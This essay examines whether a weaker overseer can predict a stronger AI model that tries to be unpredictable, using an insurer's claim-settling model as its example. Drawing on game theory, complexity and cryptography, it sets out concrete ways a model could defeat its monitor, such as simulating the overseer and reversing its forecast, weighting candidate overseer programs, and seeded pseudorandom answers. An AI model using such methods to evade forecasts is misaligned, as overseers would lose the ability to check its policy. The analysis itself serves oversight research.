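# Can an overseer with less compute predict a stronger model that wants to be unpredictable?

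## What it means to predict a model that has more compute

An overseer, which may be a person or a smaller program, tries to predict what a model with more computing power will do. In the hard case, the model also acts to make the prediction wrong. Anyone who wants to approve an AI system before it acts needs some prediction of its behaviour, and the predictor will often be the weaker party, if only because a small overseer takes less compute to run alongside the model than a large one. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a task takes, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, also address the problem of predicting a more capable system.

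Suppose an insurer lets a large model settle small claims. The model answers yes (pay) or no (refuse) to each of a thousand claims a day. A much smaller program, the overseer, reads the same claims and records a forecast before each answer. The model's policy is the rule that gives its answer to every possible claim. The rule may use chance, so that the same claim would get a yes seven times out of ten. The insurer's intended policy is roughly "pay the honest claims", and the overseer's purpose is to detect whether the model is following a different one. Here, a model "wants to be unpredictable" if its policy favours answers that the overseer gets wrong, whether or not the model has feelings.

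### Budgets and seeds

The two sides differ in compute budget, the number of elementary steps each can use on one claim. As Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, theorists study how this number grows with the size n of the problem, and rarely care whether it is ten million or twenty million. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while factoring an n-digit number by trying every divisor takes about 2ⁿ. At n = 1,000, the multiplication needs a million steps, and the factoring needs a number of steps that is itself 302 digits long. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Complexity theorists treat polynomial time as "feasible" and exponential time as "hopeless", though Aaronson admits that this convention counts some impractical algorithms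 as feasible, such as one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps.

*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2018) instead measures compute by circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in a circuit that handles inputs of one length. Circuits of polynomial size can do whatever polynomial-time programs can, so if no such circuit can predict a sequence, no such program can either. Under either measure, having a hundred times the overseer's hardware does not necessarily make a model unpredictable to the overseer in the theorists' sense, since both budgets may be polynomial. The gap matters when the model has enough compute for a particular computation and the overseer does not.

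It also matters whether randomness is true or computed. An ideal coin gives true randomness, so no amount of compute is enough to work out the next toss from the earlier ones. Computers mostly use computed randomness, in which a program applies a fixed rule to a short string, called the seed, to produce a long sequence. Anyone who has both the rule and the seed can produce the same sequence.

A computed sequence can look random for a long time. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. The curves rest on 20-byte numbers that the National Security Agency had supplied without explanation, and the best explanation anyone had was that an employee had scrambled a joke sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traces the numbers to timestamps, and Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*,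 confirmed this by recomputing them. Someone in 1997 and 1998 had fed the current time to an ordinary random number generator and used the output. A 20-byte number has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, but Valsorda calculates that choosing any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, gives barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion possibilities. The numbers had looked arbitrary because nobody had tried the right rule. Whether someone who knows the rule but not the seed can predict a computed sequence depends on how much compute they have.

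### The guessing game

The standard game theory model of this contest is matching pennies. Two players each secretly pick heads or tails, then reveal their picks together. One wins a penny if the picks match, and the other wins if they differ. In the insurer's case, the picks are yes and no. The overseer is the predictor and wins if the picks match, while the model is the avoider and wins if they differ. Each cell lists the overseer's payoff first.

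| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer forecasts yes | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Overseer forecasts no | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

No fixed pick is safe. If the overseer knew that a yes was coming, it would forecast yes; a model that knew this would answer no; and so on round the table. Chance breaks the circle. Suppose the model answers yes with probability p and the overseer, without seeing the answer, forecasts yes with probability q. The overseer's average payoff per round is the chance of a match minus the chance of a mismatch, which works out as

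(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If either side tosses a fair coin, its probability (p for the model, q for the overseer) is ½, and the product is zero whatever the other side does. Each side can therefore guarantee itself an average of zero, which game theorists call the value of the game. A side that favours one answer can be exploited. For example, a model that answers yes 60 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.2 a round to an overseer that always forecasts yes.

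An average score of zero means the overseer predicts correctly half the time. The overseer can guarantee at least that average by tossing a coin each round, and the model can hold it to that average in the same way, however much compute the other side has. This works as long as the coins are truly random and the other side cannot see them before it chooses, so the only resource either side needs is random bits. Budinich and Fortnow point out that the game over n rounds has one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), in which both players toss a fresh coin every round and so use n random bits each.

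The insurer's model can't freely randomize its decisions, because deciding claims by coin toss would pay half the fraudulent ones. A model that must also perform well enough to stay in use can randomize only where either answer would be acceptable.

### Why a choice may be hard to forecast

An overseer may predict a model's answer wrongly because the answer takes too much computation to work out, depends on chaotic events in the world, or is random, or because the model chose it to defeat the prediction. The model is trying to be unpredictable only in the last case, so wrong predictions alone don't show that it is.

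Chess engines are the usual example of systems that take too much work to predict. Stockfish 18, a free engine, is stronger than any human even on old hardware, and on the fastest machines it searches over 500 million positions a second. The rules of chess and the program are public, and the next move follows from them. But Turing, in a passage that Aaronson quotes, called it a fallacy to assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. An overseer that can search only 500 positions a second will often fail to predict the move, though it can still predict with near certainty that Stockfish will beat a human opponent.

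*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the point about moves into a short proof. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. The proof has a gap, because someone with enough compute to run a copy of the system could predict every decision without being any smarter. The proof also covers only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy grants that better-than-chance forecasts remain possible. This is a large concession for yes-or-no answers, since an overseer could be right about 95 claims in 100 without contradicting the proof.

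Strength alone doesn't determine who can predict whom either. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) measured how often chess engines pick the move that a human player actually made. Strong versions of the neural-network engine Leela matched at most 46 per cent of human moves, and one version matched 40 per cent whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. These rates are far better than random guessing among the legal moves, but they are also far from certainty, because Leela searches for good moves and humans often play other ones.

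In very simple settings the difficulty disappears. *Vingean Uncertainty*, an article on the website Arbital, notes that a smarter player cannot surprise anyone in a closed domain where the best play is already known. Noughts and crosses is one example, and most insurance claims are presumably similar. On a clear-cut claim, the small overseer knows the right answer as well as the large model does, so it can easily predict the model's answer if the model is trying to give the right one.

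Some answers depend on events that no amount of compute can forecast. Whether the model will pay for storm damage to a certain roof next month depends on whether there is a storm. Small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, and *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the weather as the classic case: after about ten days, simulations do worse than historical averages for the same place. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds pinball, where neither a person nor any machine can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times on the way back. In such cases, the model could not forecast its own answer either. This difficulty ends once the storm has passed and the model has the claim. Even beforehand, the statistics are often predictable, though Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the statistics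 themselves change unpredictably over time.

The computers that run language models introduce a smaller disturbance of this kind. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that one model gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same prompt, even though it was set to always choose the most likely next piece of text. The answers varied with the load on the server, because the number of requests running together changed the order in which the machine added numbers, and therefore the rounding. When the researchers removed that dependence, all 1,000 answers were identical.

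A language model usually assigns a probability to each possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. On a borderline claim, this draw may decide between yes and no even if the model isn't trying to be unpredictable. An overseer that knows the policy perfectly still can't predict the answer unless it also has the random seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that accepts a seed with each request and reproduces the sampled output exactly.

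The remaining case is a model that chooses its answers to make the overseer's forecast wrong. It could work out the forecast and do the opposite, but this takes enough compute to reproduce the overseer's calculation, and it fails if the overseer forecasts at random. Or it could give answers that look random to anyone with the overseer's compute, which requires a random source or a seed that the overseer cannot access. In a day's record of yes-or-no answers, this deliberate randomness can look the same as the randomness of ordinary sampling. Forecast accuracy that stays far below half would be stronger evidence that the model is working against the overseer, because chance would not keep producing it, but an overseer with a wrong theory of the model could also score that low.

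### Four tasks for an overseer

An overseer might name the model's next action, give the probability of each possible action, forecast the outcome of many actions, or recognise a bad action once the model has taken it. An overseer that can't name the next action may still be able to do any of the others.

Suppose the model answers yes or no to each of 1,000 borderline claims by flipping a fair coin. An overseer that gives each claim a 50 per cent chance of a yes has predicted the policy exactly, but it can guess only about half of the individual answers correctly. It can predict the total number of yeses more closely. That total has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 16, so it will fall between 469 and 531 in roughly 19 batches out of 20.

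When a model is purposeful, a forecaster's odds on its single actions, even if honest, do not contain everything the forecaster believes about the outcome. *Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Yudkowsky, a weak chess player, imagines writing down the odds of each move that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, might make in any position. A computer then plays by drawing moves at random from those odds. Yudkowsky's forecast for every turn is the same for both players, yet he expects to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov, because an unlikely move is probably a blunder if the computer makes it but probably something Yudkowsky missed if Kasparov does.

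The rest comes from knowing the player's goal and skill. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through a strange city. The visitor can't predict a single turn but can predict that the car will reach the airport, because they know the friend wants them to catch the flight and can find the way. Similarly, an overseer can predict that a competent model will settle the claims well if the overseer knows that this is the model's goal. But if the model may be working against the overseer, the overseer can't be sure what the model's goal is.

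An overseer can recognise a bad action without having predicted it. If the model pays a claim for a car that the insurer never covered, the overseer can catch the error by checking the customer list, however obscure the computation behind the payment. Aaronson describes a class of problems, NP, in which anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may be very hard. Sudoku is a familiar example. But some bad actions have no quick check. If the model refuses an honest claim on a plausible pretext, the overseer may have to redo the whole investigation to find out. The overseer also can't check an action until the model has chosen it. An insurer can recover a wrong payment, but when an action can't be undone, recognising it helps only if the overseer can check it before it takes effect.

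## Simulating the predictor and doing the opposite

A model with enough compute can defeat a forecast by running the overseer's program on the claim to see which answer it forecasts, then giving the other one. Philosophers debated this method in the 1960s because it seemed to make some choices impossible to predict even in a world where nothing happens by chance.

### Scriven's argument

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, began with forecasts that fail because people learn of them. In one example, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The refusal shows the driver that the agent expects another accident, and the driver may then take more care and prove the agent wrong. Scriven went on to consider a person who hears nothing of the forecast but can work it out. The predictor draws its forecast from a body of information, which includes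 facts about the avoider and also the laws or skills that turn those facts into a forecast. The argument assumes three things about the avoider:

1. It chooses rationally between two or more options and is able to take any of them.
2. It would rather take a bad option by surprise than a good one that the predictor saw coming. If ūᵢ is the value of option i when the predictor has forecast it, and u is the bonus for a surprise, then u > max ūᵢ − min ūᵢ.
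3. It knows the predictor's information, and it has time to calculate whatever that information implies about its own choice.

Suppose the information correctly implies that the avoider will answer yes. The avoider has the same information, so it reaches the same forecast. It values the surprise more than the better answer, so it answers no, which contradicts the supposition that the forecast was correct. Scriven concludes that the information must imply either a false forecast or no forecast.

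The inequality for u is hard to satisfy. Suppose a correct answer on a clear-cut claim is worth 10 to the insurer's model, a wrong answer 0, and a surprise 2. The model will not contradict a correct forecast on that claim, because a surprising wrong answer is worth only 2. It will contradict the overseer only on borderline claims, where the values of the two answers differ by less than 2, so the overseer loses its forecasts only on those claims.

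Scriven also calculates how much the method gains over choosing at random. An avoider that picks at random among n options still matches the forecast one time in n, so working out the forecast gains it an extra u/n, where u is the value of a surprise. That is half of u for a yes-or-no answer and a hundredth of u for a choice among a hundred options.

Scriven thinks the argument also holds when the predictor forecasts frequencies instead of single answers. If the predictor concludes that the avoider will say yes r per cent of the time, the avoider can say yes (100 − r) per cent of the time. This method fails at r = 50, because the avoider then says yes exactly as often as predicted. The avoider could still make that forecast false by saying yes more often, but its single answers would then be easier to guess.

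An onlooker who watches both the predictor and the avoider is harder to defeat. If the avoider always contradicts the predictor, and the predictor has forecast yes, the onlooker can forecast no. The avoider may want to defeat the onlooker too, but Scriven notes that the number of predictors it can defeat is at most one less than the number of options it has. If two overseers disagree about a yes-or-no answer, one of them will be right.

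The argument doesn't depend on the avoider being human. Scriven thought it would be easy to program the contrary motive into a computer and to arrange the shared information.

### The hidden premise

In their 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson accept Scriven's logic but object to an unstated assumption. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had enough compute to finish its calculation. The avoider must also have enough to finish copying that calculation. But the amount each needs depends on how much the other computes. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both can finish against each other the Compatibility Premise, and they see no reason to believe it.

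Suppose the predictor and the avoider each work by running a complete copy of the other. They can't both succeed, because the predictor needs at least as many steps as the avoider takes, while the avoider needs at least one more step than the predictor takes in order to reverse the answer.

Lewis and Richardson draw two diagrams of a predictor and an avoider. In both, a point's height is the amount of calculation available to the predictor, and its distance to the right is the amount available to the avoider. In the diagram where the Compatibility Premise holds, both sides finish their calculations in an area at the upper right, and every forecast there fails, as Scriven said. The other diagram has no such area, because at least one side runs out of compute at every point.

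| | Avoider finishes | Avoider does not finish |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor finishes | The avoider contradicts the forecast (possible only if the Compatibility Premise holds) | The forecast is right |
| Predictor does not finish | The predictor can only guess, and the avoider may be able to copy the guess | Guess against guess |

An overseer with less compute than the model is in the lower right of the diagram, where the avoider finishes and the predictor does not. The overseer can then do worse than if it guessed blindly. A program that runs out of time still has to record a forecast, and if its rule is to forecast yes when in doubt, the model can work that out and answer no. The overseer is then wrong on every claim where the model contradicts it. Reversing the forecast at the last moment doesn't help. As Lewis and Richardson point out, the avoider copies the final forecast, however many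 reversals went into it.

Their reply is therefore little help to an overseer with a fixed compute budget. They agree that for any predictor there could be an avoider it cannot predict, and they also hold that for any avoider there could be a predictor, with more compute, that can predict it. They deny that one avoider could defeat every possible predictor, which Scriven needed for "essential" unpredictability.

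Scriven might answer by imagining an avoider without limits, which delays its choice until it has either copied the forecast or found that the predictor will never finish. Lewis and Richardson admit that nobody could predict such an avoider, but they deny that it could exist. If an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor. If either of them finishes when they face each other, the other can finish too, which makes the Compatibility Premise true. If the premise is false, neither ever stops, so an unlimited avoider would have to be able to calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson accept an avoider with any finite limit, however high, but not one that can calculate forever. The insurer's model has a finite limit, because it has to settle a thousand claims a day, but to avoid prediction it only needs a higher limit than the overseer's.

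### What if the model can see the forecast?

Simulating a predictor to reproduce its forecast takes compute, but a model that is shown the forecast can read it with almost none. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a device with a red light and a green light that receives a forecast of which light it will turn on, and turns on the other. Anyone could build this device, and as long as it received the forecast, it would defeat even a predictor that knew every law of nature and the complete state of the world and could calculate without limit.

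In a 2010 paper that Dorst discusses, Rummens and Cuypers attribute the puzzle to the predictor being part of the world it predicts. Call the forecast P and the action A, each either 0 or 1. The device makes A the opposite of P, while a correct forecast requires P to equal A, so P would have to equal its own opposite. Someone outside that world can still predict the action. For example, if the predictor prints 0 whenever it finds no consistent answer, the outsider can calculate that the device will choose 1. The predictor can calculate this too, but if it printed 1, the device would choose 0. On this reading, Lewis and Richardson overemphasize the amount of calculation. Even a predictor with unlimited compute fails if it must print its forecast at a fixed time and the device reads the forecast before acting.

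Dorst agrees that this matters but doesn't think it resolves the puzzle, because it doesn't explain why such a predictor and such a device can't exist in the same world. An overseer is in much the same position as the outsider if the model never sees the forecast and the forecast changes nothing the model can see before it answers. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) state that if an agent always does the opposite of what it hears, the predictor either is inaccurate or does not share its prediction. If the overseer keeps its forecasts secret, the model has to calculate them itself, so the two compute budgets matter again.

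### Running every program

Computer scientists have proved precise versions of the claim that the side with more compute wins. They treat the avoider's answers as an endless sequence of bits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the predictor as a program that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, first shows that every predictor has a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. If p is the predictor, and p(x₁…xₙ) is its forecast after the bits x₁ to xₙ, the sequence is

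x₁ = 1 − p(no bits), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

Scriven's avoider can produce this sequence with a copy of p and a few extra instructions to flip each forecast, so it is only slightly longer than p.

Legg's lemma shows that, for any time limit set by an increasing computable function f, a single predictor can learn to predict every sequence computable within that limit. A sequence is within the limit if some program can write its nth bit in fewer than f(n) steps for all large enough n. For each such sequence, the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. Legg uses f(n) = 2ⁿ, which already allows an enormous amount of time. The result also holds for faster-growing f, but the predictor then needs even more time.

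In Legg's lemma, the sequence doesn't react to the forecasts. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* turns prediction into a game between a predictor and an avoider, each of which sees all the other's past moves before making its next one. Proposition 1 states that for any such f, there is a predictor that eventually predicts every avoider whose running time stays below f. There is also an avoider that eventually defeats every predictor under the same limit.

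The proof adapts Legg's construction. To forecast bit n + 1, the predictor does the following:

1. It takes every possible program that is at most n bits long.
2. It gives each program the record of past forecasts, which is what the avoider has seen, and runs it for f(n + 1) steps or until it has written n + 1 bits.
3. It keeps only the programs that wrote all n + 1 bits and whose first n bits match what the avoider actually did.
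4. It goes through the remaining programs in a fixed order, shortest first, and forecasts the next bit of the first one. If none remain, it forecasts 1.

Once n is large enough, the avoider's program is always among those that remain. A program earlier in the order may make a wrong forecast, but then it no longer matches the record, and the predictor never uses it again. Only finitely many programs come earlier, so the mistakes must end. Hibbard builds the avoider by using the same prediction program to predict the predictor, then flipping its output.

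These two programs also give an exact example of Lewis and Richardson's objection. If both ran within the limit f, then from some point on the predictor would always be right about the avoider, and the avoider would always prove it wrong. That is a contradiction, so at least one of the programs must exceed the limit that they impose on their opponents.

The construction requires an impractical amount of computation. There are about 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most n bits, and the predictor may run each for f(n + 1) steps. With Legg's choice of f, this comes to about 4ⁿ⁺¹ steps for a single forecast. Hibbard cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. The predictor would exceed that number at about the 200th claim, a fifth of the way through the insurer's first day.

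"Eventually" can also mean after a very long time. The construction allows one mistake for each program before the right one, and if the avoider's program is 100 bits long, there may be 10³⁰ of those. The theorem therefore shows that a large enough advantage is always eventually sufficient, but it gives no reason to think that ten or a thousand times the overseer's compute is enough.

Hibbard tested smaller advantages in compute with simple programs that look up past play in a table. A bigger table can hold longer stretches of play, so Hibbard used table size as the measure of compute. The two sides usually began with tables of equal size, and each table grew when its owner won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side ended up with all the table space and kept it. This result depends heavily on the rule that winners gain compute. An overseer doesn't normally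 give the model more compute after each wrong forecast, so the experiments are better evidence about markets or arms races than about oversight. They still suggest that the larger table tends to win even at modest sizes.

Hibbard also found that when he had the programs make random choices more often, neither side could keep all the resources. This matters for the overseer because, as in matching pennies, extra compute doesn't help against an opponent that chooses by flipping a fair coin.

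### When extra compute hurts

An agent that wants to be unpredictable loses nothing by simulating its predictor, but one that wants a favourable prediction may lose a great deal. The usual example is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which a predictor offers an agent two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

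In many versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is more powerful than the agent and predicts its choice by simulating it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that the agent should then take only the closed box, because it might itself be the simulation, and its choice would then determine whether the predictor puts the money in.

In the version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", which Vladimir Slepnev posted in 2011, the agent has more compute than the predictor. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent reasons. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out whether the closed box is full. Either way, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. But the predictor can foresee this reasoning without simulating anything, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets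 $1,000 instead of $1 million.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, formalizes the story by having the agent and the predictor search for mathematical proofs about each other. In one case, the predictor can search without limit, but only for proofs from the axioms of ordinary arithmetic. The agent can use the stronger axioms of set theory, but can only search for proofs up to a fixed length. This agent takes one box and gets the million. When the two swap methods, so the agent has the unlimited search, it takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. Compute may not fully explain the difference, because the swap also gives the agent the weaker axioms, from which it cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. A comment on the post suggests that an agent in that position might even be right to take both boxes.

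*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) retells another of Slepnev's examples, in which a human plays against an agent that can simulate the human completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The human expects the agent to foresee the human's number and choose the best response, and so writes 9. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1. The human does better because they are easy to predict and know it. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor does worse.

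The same ability helps or hurts depending on what the model wants. In matching pennies, the avoider gains exactly what the predictor loses. In Newcomb's problem, the money comes from the predictor, who gives it only to an agent that would leave the $1,000 behind even after finding out what was in the closed box. An insurer might do something similar by letting the model settle large claims only if the overseer forecasts that it will settle them honestly. A model that wanted to settle large claims would then have a reason to be predictable. It could choose its policy in advance and keep to it whatever it later learned about the forecast, which Soares and Fallenstein call policy selection. They show that this does at least as well as deciding afresh after each observation, and better in problems like these. The overseer would still have to tell whether the model had really committed itself.

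### Hidden forecasts

Scriven's avoider knows everything that goes into the forecast, so an overseer can escape the argument by keeping some of that information secret. Suppose the model believes that the overseer still runs last month's program, but the overseer has changed its method. On each borderline claim, it now runs the old program to find out which forecast the model expects, and then forecasts the opposite. This takes hardly any more compute than the old program did, and it works however much compute the model has.

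It also works only until the model notices. Scriven expected an avoider to discover such mistakes once the predictor began acting on its forecasts, and advised a predictor with secret information to save it for when there was a lot to gain. After that, the avoider would improve its copy of the predictor or start choosing at random.

Suppose a model knows that the overseer uses one of N programs but never learns which one. Each program gives a definite forecast from the record so far, and the model has enough compute to run all N before each answer. The programs may disagree, so the model can't always make all of them wrong, but it can stop every one of them from doing much better than chance.

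The model keeps a score dᵢ for each program i, equal to the number of rounds the program forecast correctly minus the number it forecast wrongly. It assigns program i the weight exp(ηdᵢ), where η is a small positive number, so programs that have done well count for more. Before each answer, the model adds up the weights of the programs that forecast yes and, separately, of those that forecast no, then gives the answer with the smaller total.

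Let Φ be the total weight. A right forecast multiplies a program's weight by e^η, and a wrong one multiplies it by e^−η. At most half the weight was behind the answer the model gave, so after the round the total is at most

Φ × (e^η + e^−η)/2 ≤ Φ × e^(η²/2).

(To check the inequality, write both sides as power series in η and compare them term by term.) All the scores start at zero, so Φ starts at N, and after n rounds it is at most N × e^(nη²/2). No single program can weigh more than the total, which means that exp(ηdᵢ) ≤ N × e^(nη²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

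dᵢ ≤ (ln N)/η + nη/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(2 ln N / n), and there it equals √(2n ln N). A program with score dᵢ has been right (n + dᵢ)/2 times, so no program is right more than

n/2 + √(n ln N / 2)

times. For 1,000 programs and 10,000 borderline claims, the limit is about 5,186 correct forecasts, or 51.9 per cent. With a million programs it rises only to 52.6 per cent. For comparison, if 1,000 people each guessed all 10,000 answers by tossing coins, the luckiest would typically get about 5,160 right.

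Machine-learning theorists study the same mathematics from the predictor's side, under the name "prediction with expert advice". In each round, a learner receives forecasts from N experts and tries to do almost as well as the best of them. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) cites the standard theorem that, over T rounds, a learner that randomizes its predictions can keep its expected losses within a constant times √(T log N) of the best expert's. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) describes the game with an adversary that chooses the true answers but must leave at least one expert with few mistakes, a restriction that the insurer's model does not face.

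The overseer may do far worse than the upper limit of 51.9 per cent. If all 1,000 programs forecast yes on some claim, the model answers no and they are all wrong. An overseer could prevent this by pairing every program with another that always forecasts the opposite, so that exactly half the programs are right each time. If it then picked one program at random, it could expect to be right half the time, as long as the model never learned which one it had picked.

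That secret is hard to keep if the model ever sees the forecasts. Each forecast rules out the programs that would have forecast otherwise, and if each one ruled out half of the remaining programs, ten forecasts would be enough to identify one program in a thousand. The method also requires the model to do a thousand times the overseer's work on every claim, if all the programs use the same amount of compute. And it limits the overseer's accuracy only on claims where the model is willing to give either answer.

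### Private randomness

An overseer does not need to hide its program if it can toss coins in secret. Suppose it tosses a fair coin for each borderline claim, forecasts yes on heads and no on tails, and hides the result until the model has answered. Even with a full copy of the overseer's program, the model cannot compute the forecast, because the forecast depends on the coin. The model therefore cannot guarantee that even one forecast is wrong, and its chance of contradicting 20 in a row is about one in a million.

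An overseer that guesses by flipping a fair coin is right half the time on average, as in matching pennies. A biased coin would do worse because, as Legg points out, an avoider can simulate a predictor that uses chance, estimate how likely it is to forecast each answer, and give the less likely one.

An overseer that guesses by flipping a fair coin also makes no use of what it knows. Suppose its ordinary program would be right on 95 per cent of claims if the model weren't trying to defeat it. If the overseer follows this program 60 per cent of the time and forecasts the opposite the rest of the time, it will be right about 59 per cent of the time with a cooperative model and 40 per cent with one that always contradicts the program. Over many rounds, the overseer can adjust these odds as it sees how well its program is doing.

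An overseer that computes its "coin tosses" from a short seed is less safe than one that tosses a real coin. Hibbard notes that an opponent with a large enough advantage in compute will defeat computed randomness, and here the model has the advantage.

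## Choices that only look random

A model can also compute random-looking answers from a short seed, and having more compute than the overseer then helps it stay unpredictable. The overseer might find these answers as hard to forecast as truly random ones, even if it knew the rule for computing them.

*Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) explains the idea with a game in which Alice tosses a coin and Bob guesses how it will land. If Bob guesses before the toss, he is right half the time. Once the coin is in the air, its motion determines the result, but Bob doesn't know the motion accurately enough to guess any better. Instruments that measure the motion help him only if he also has a computer that can calculate the result before the coin lands. The coin is the same in every version, so whether it is random to Bob depends on his information and compute.

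### When two processes look the same

Write a record of n yes-or-no answers as a string of n bits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let X and Y be two processes that produce such records, such as a model with a seed and a fair coin. A test D is a program that reads a record and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on records from X and on records from Y:

|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]|.

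X and Y are computationally indistinguishable, for given values of s and ε, if no test that takes at most s steps has an advantage greater than ε. Theorists usually let n grow and require the advantage of every polynomial-time test to shrink faster than every inverse power of n (1/n, 1/n² and so on). The version with explicit values of s and ε is more useful for an overseer with a fixed budget.

Statistical distance compares the two processes without any limit on compute. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, define it as

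½ Σ |Pr[X = v] − Pr[Y = v]|,

where the sum runs over all possible records v. It equals the largest advantage that any test could have with unlimited compute. If the distance is at most ε, no overseer can do better than ε, however large it is. But two processes can be far apart in this sense and still look the same to a limited test.

The University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) gives the example of a program that prints eight bits at a time. The bits are random, except that the second, third and sixth always contain an even number of ones. Any two bits are still equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11, so a test that reads only two has an advantage of zero. A test that adds the second, third and sixth bits has an advantage of ½, because their sum is always even for this program but even only half the time for coin tosses.

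### Stretching a seed

A pseudorandom generator is a public program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. No test within the budget can distinguish that string from coin tosses with an advantage greater than ε. Generators that pass every efficient test exist if and only if one-way functions exist. Most theorists believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

A generator's output is far from random when measured by statistical distance. A seed of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so the generator can produce at most 2ᵏ of the 2ⁿ possible records. A test with unlimited compute could list these records and output 1 only for records on the list. With a 128-bit seed and 1,000 answers, coin tosses would produce a record on the list with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁷², so the statistical distance is almost exactly 1. But making the list requires running the generator on 2¹²⁸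 seeds. According to the University of Ottawa lecture, this work depends on the length of the seed and hardly at all on the length of the output, so watching the model for longer doesn't shorten the list.

"Pseudorandom" describes a program whose seed is random, not any single record of its output. An overseer also cannot establish that a program is pseudorandom by running tests on it. Goldreich warns that typical random number generators have at best passed a particular set of statistical tests and may fail the next test.

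The model can produce a long record with a generator that adds only one bit to its seed. It runs the generator on the k-bit seed to get k + 1 bits, uses the last bit as its answer, and keeps the other k bits as the seed for the next claim. Goldreich proves that the resulting sequence is pseudorandom if the one-bit generator is.

This method suits a model that answers one claim after another, but a policy must answer every possible claim, in any order. To answer claim 900,000, the model would have to work through all the earlier ones or keep a record of where it stopped. Several copies of the model running in parallel would have to coordinate which copy uses which bits. Cryptographers have the same problem when they encrypt many messages with one key. According to lecture slides from MIT, a generator can be used for this only if the sender keeps track of its state, whereas a pseudorandom function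 needs no memory.

A pseudorandom function uses a seed to assign an answer to every possible input. Even a test that can query any inputs can't distinguish it, with an advantage greater than ε, from a function whose answers were all set by coin tosses. Nobody could write down the second function. *Pseudorandom Functions* (Garg, 2026) calculates that a random function from n bits to n bits takes n·2ⁿ bits to describe. Even a table with one yes or no for each 256-bit claim code would need 2²⁵⁶ bits.

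Goldreich describes how to build a pseudorandom function from any generator G that doubles the length of its seed. Call the two halves of its output G₀ and G₁. The model starts with a string s equal to the seed and reads the claim's 256-bit code one bit at a time, replacing s with G₀(s) at each 0 and with G₁(s) at each 1. After the last bit, it can use the first bit of s as its answer. The possible paths form a tree with 2²⁵⁶ endpoints, but for any one claim the model follows a single path and runs the generator only 256 times. The function looks random because any test that could distinguish it from a truly random function could also distinguish G's output from random strings at some level of the tree.

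An overseer that can't tell such a function from a random one will correctly forecast only about half the answers to new claims. It can forecast the answer to every repeated claim, because the function always gives the same answer to the same claim.

### From recognising to forecasting

A sequence is pseudorandom exactly when no efficient program can predict its next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than chance. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, who introduced cryptographic generators, defined them by this condition. As Hubáček and colleagues recount, Andrew Yao then proved that it is equivalent to passing every efficient test for telling the sequence from coin tosses. This holds even though forecasting a model's next answer seems harder than telling its past answers from coin tosses.

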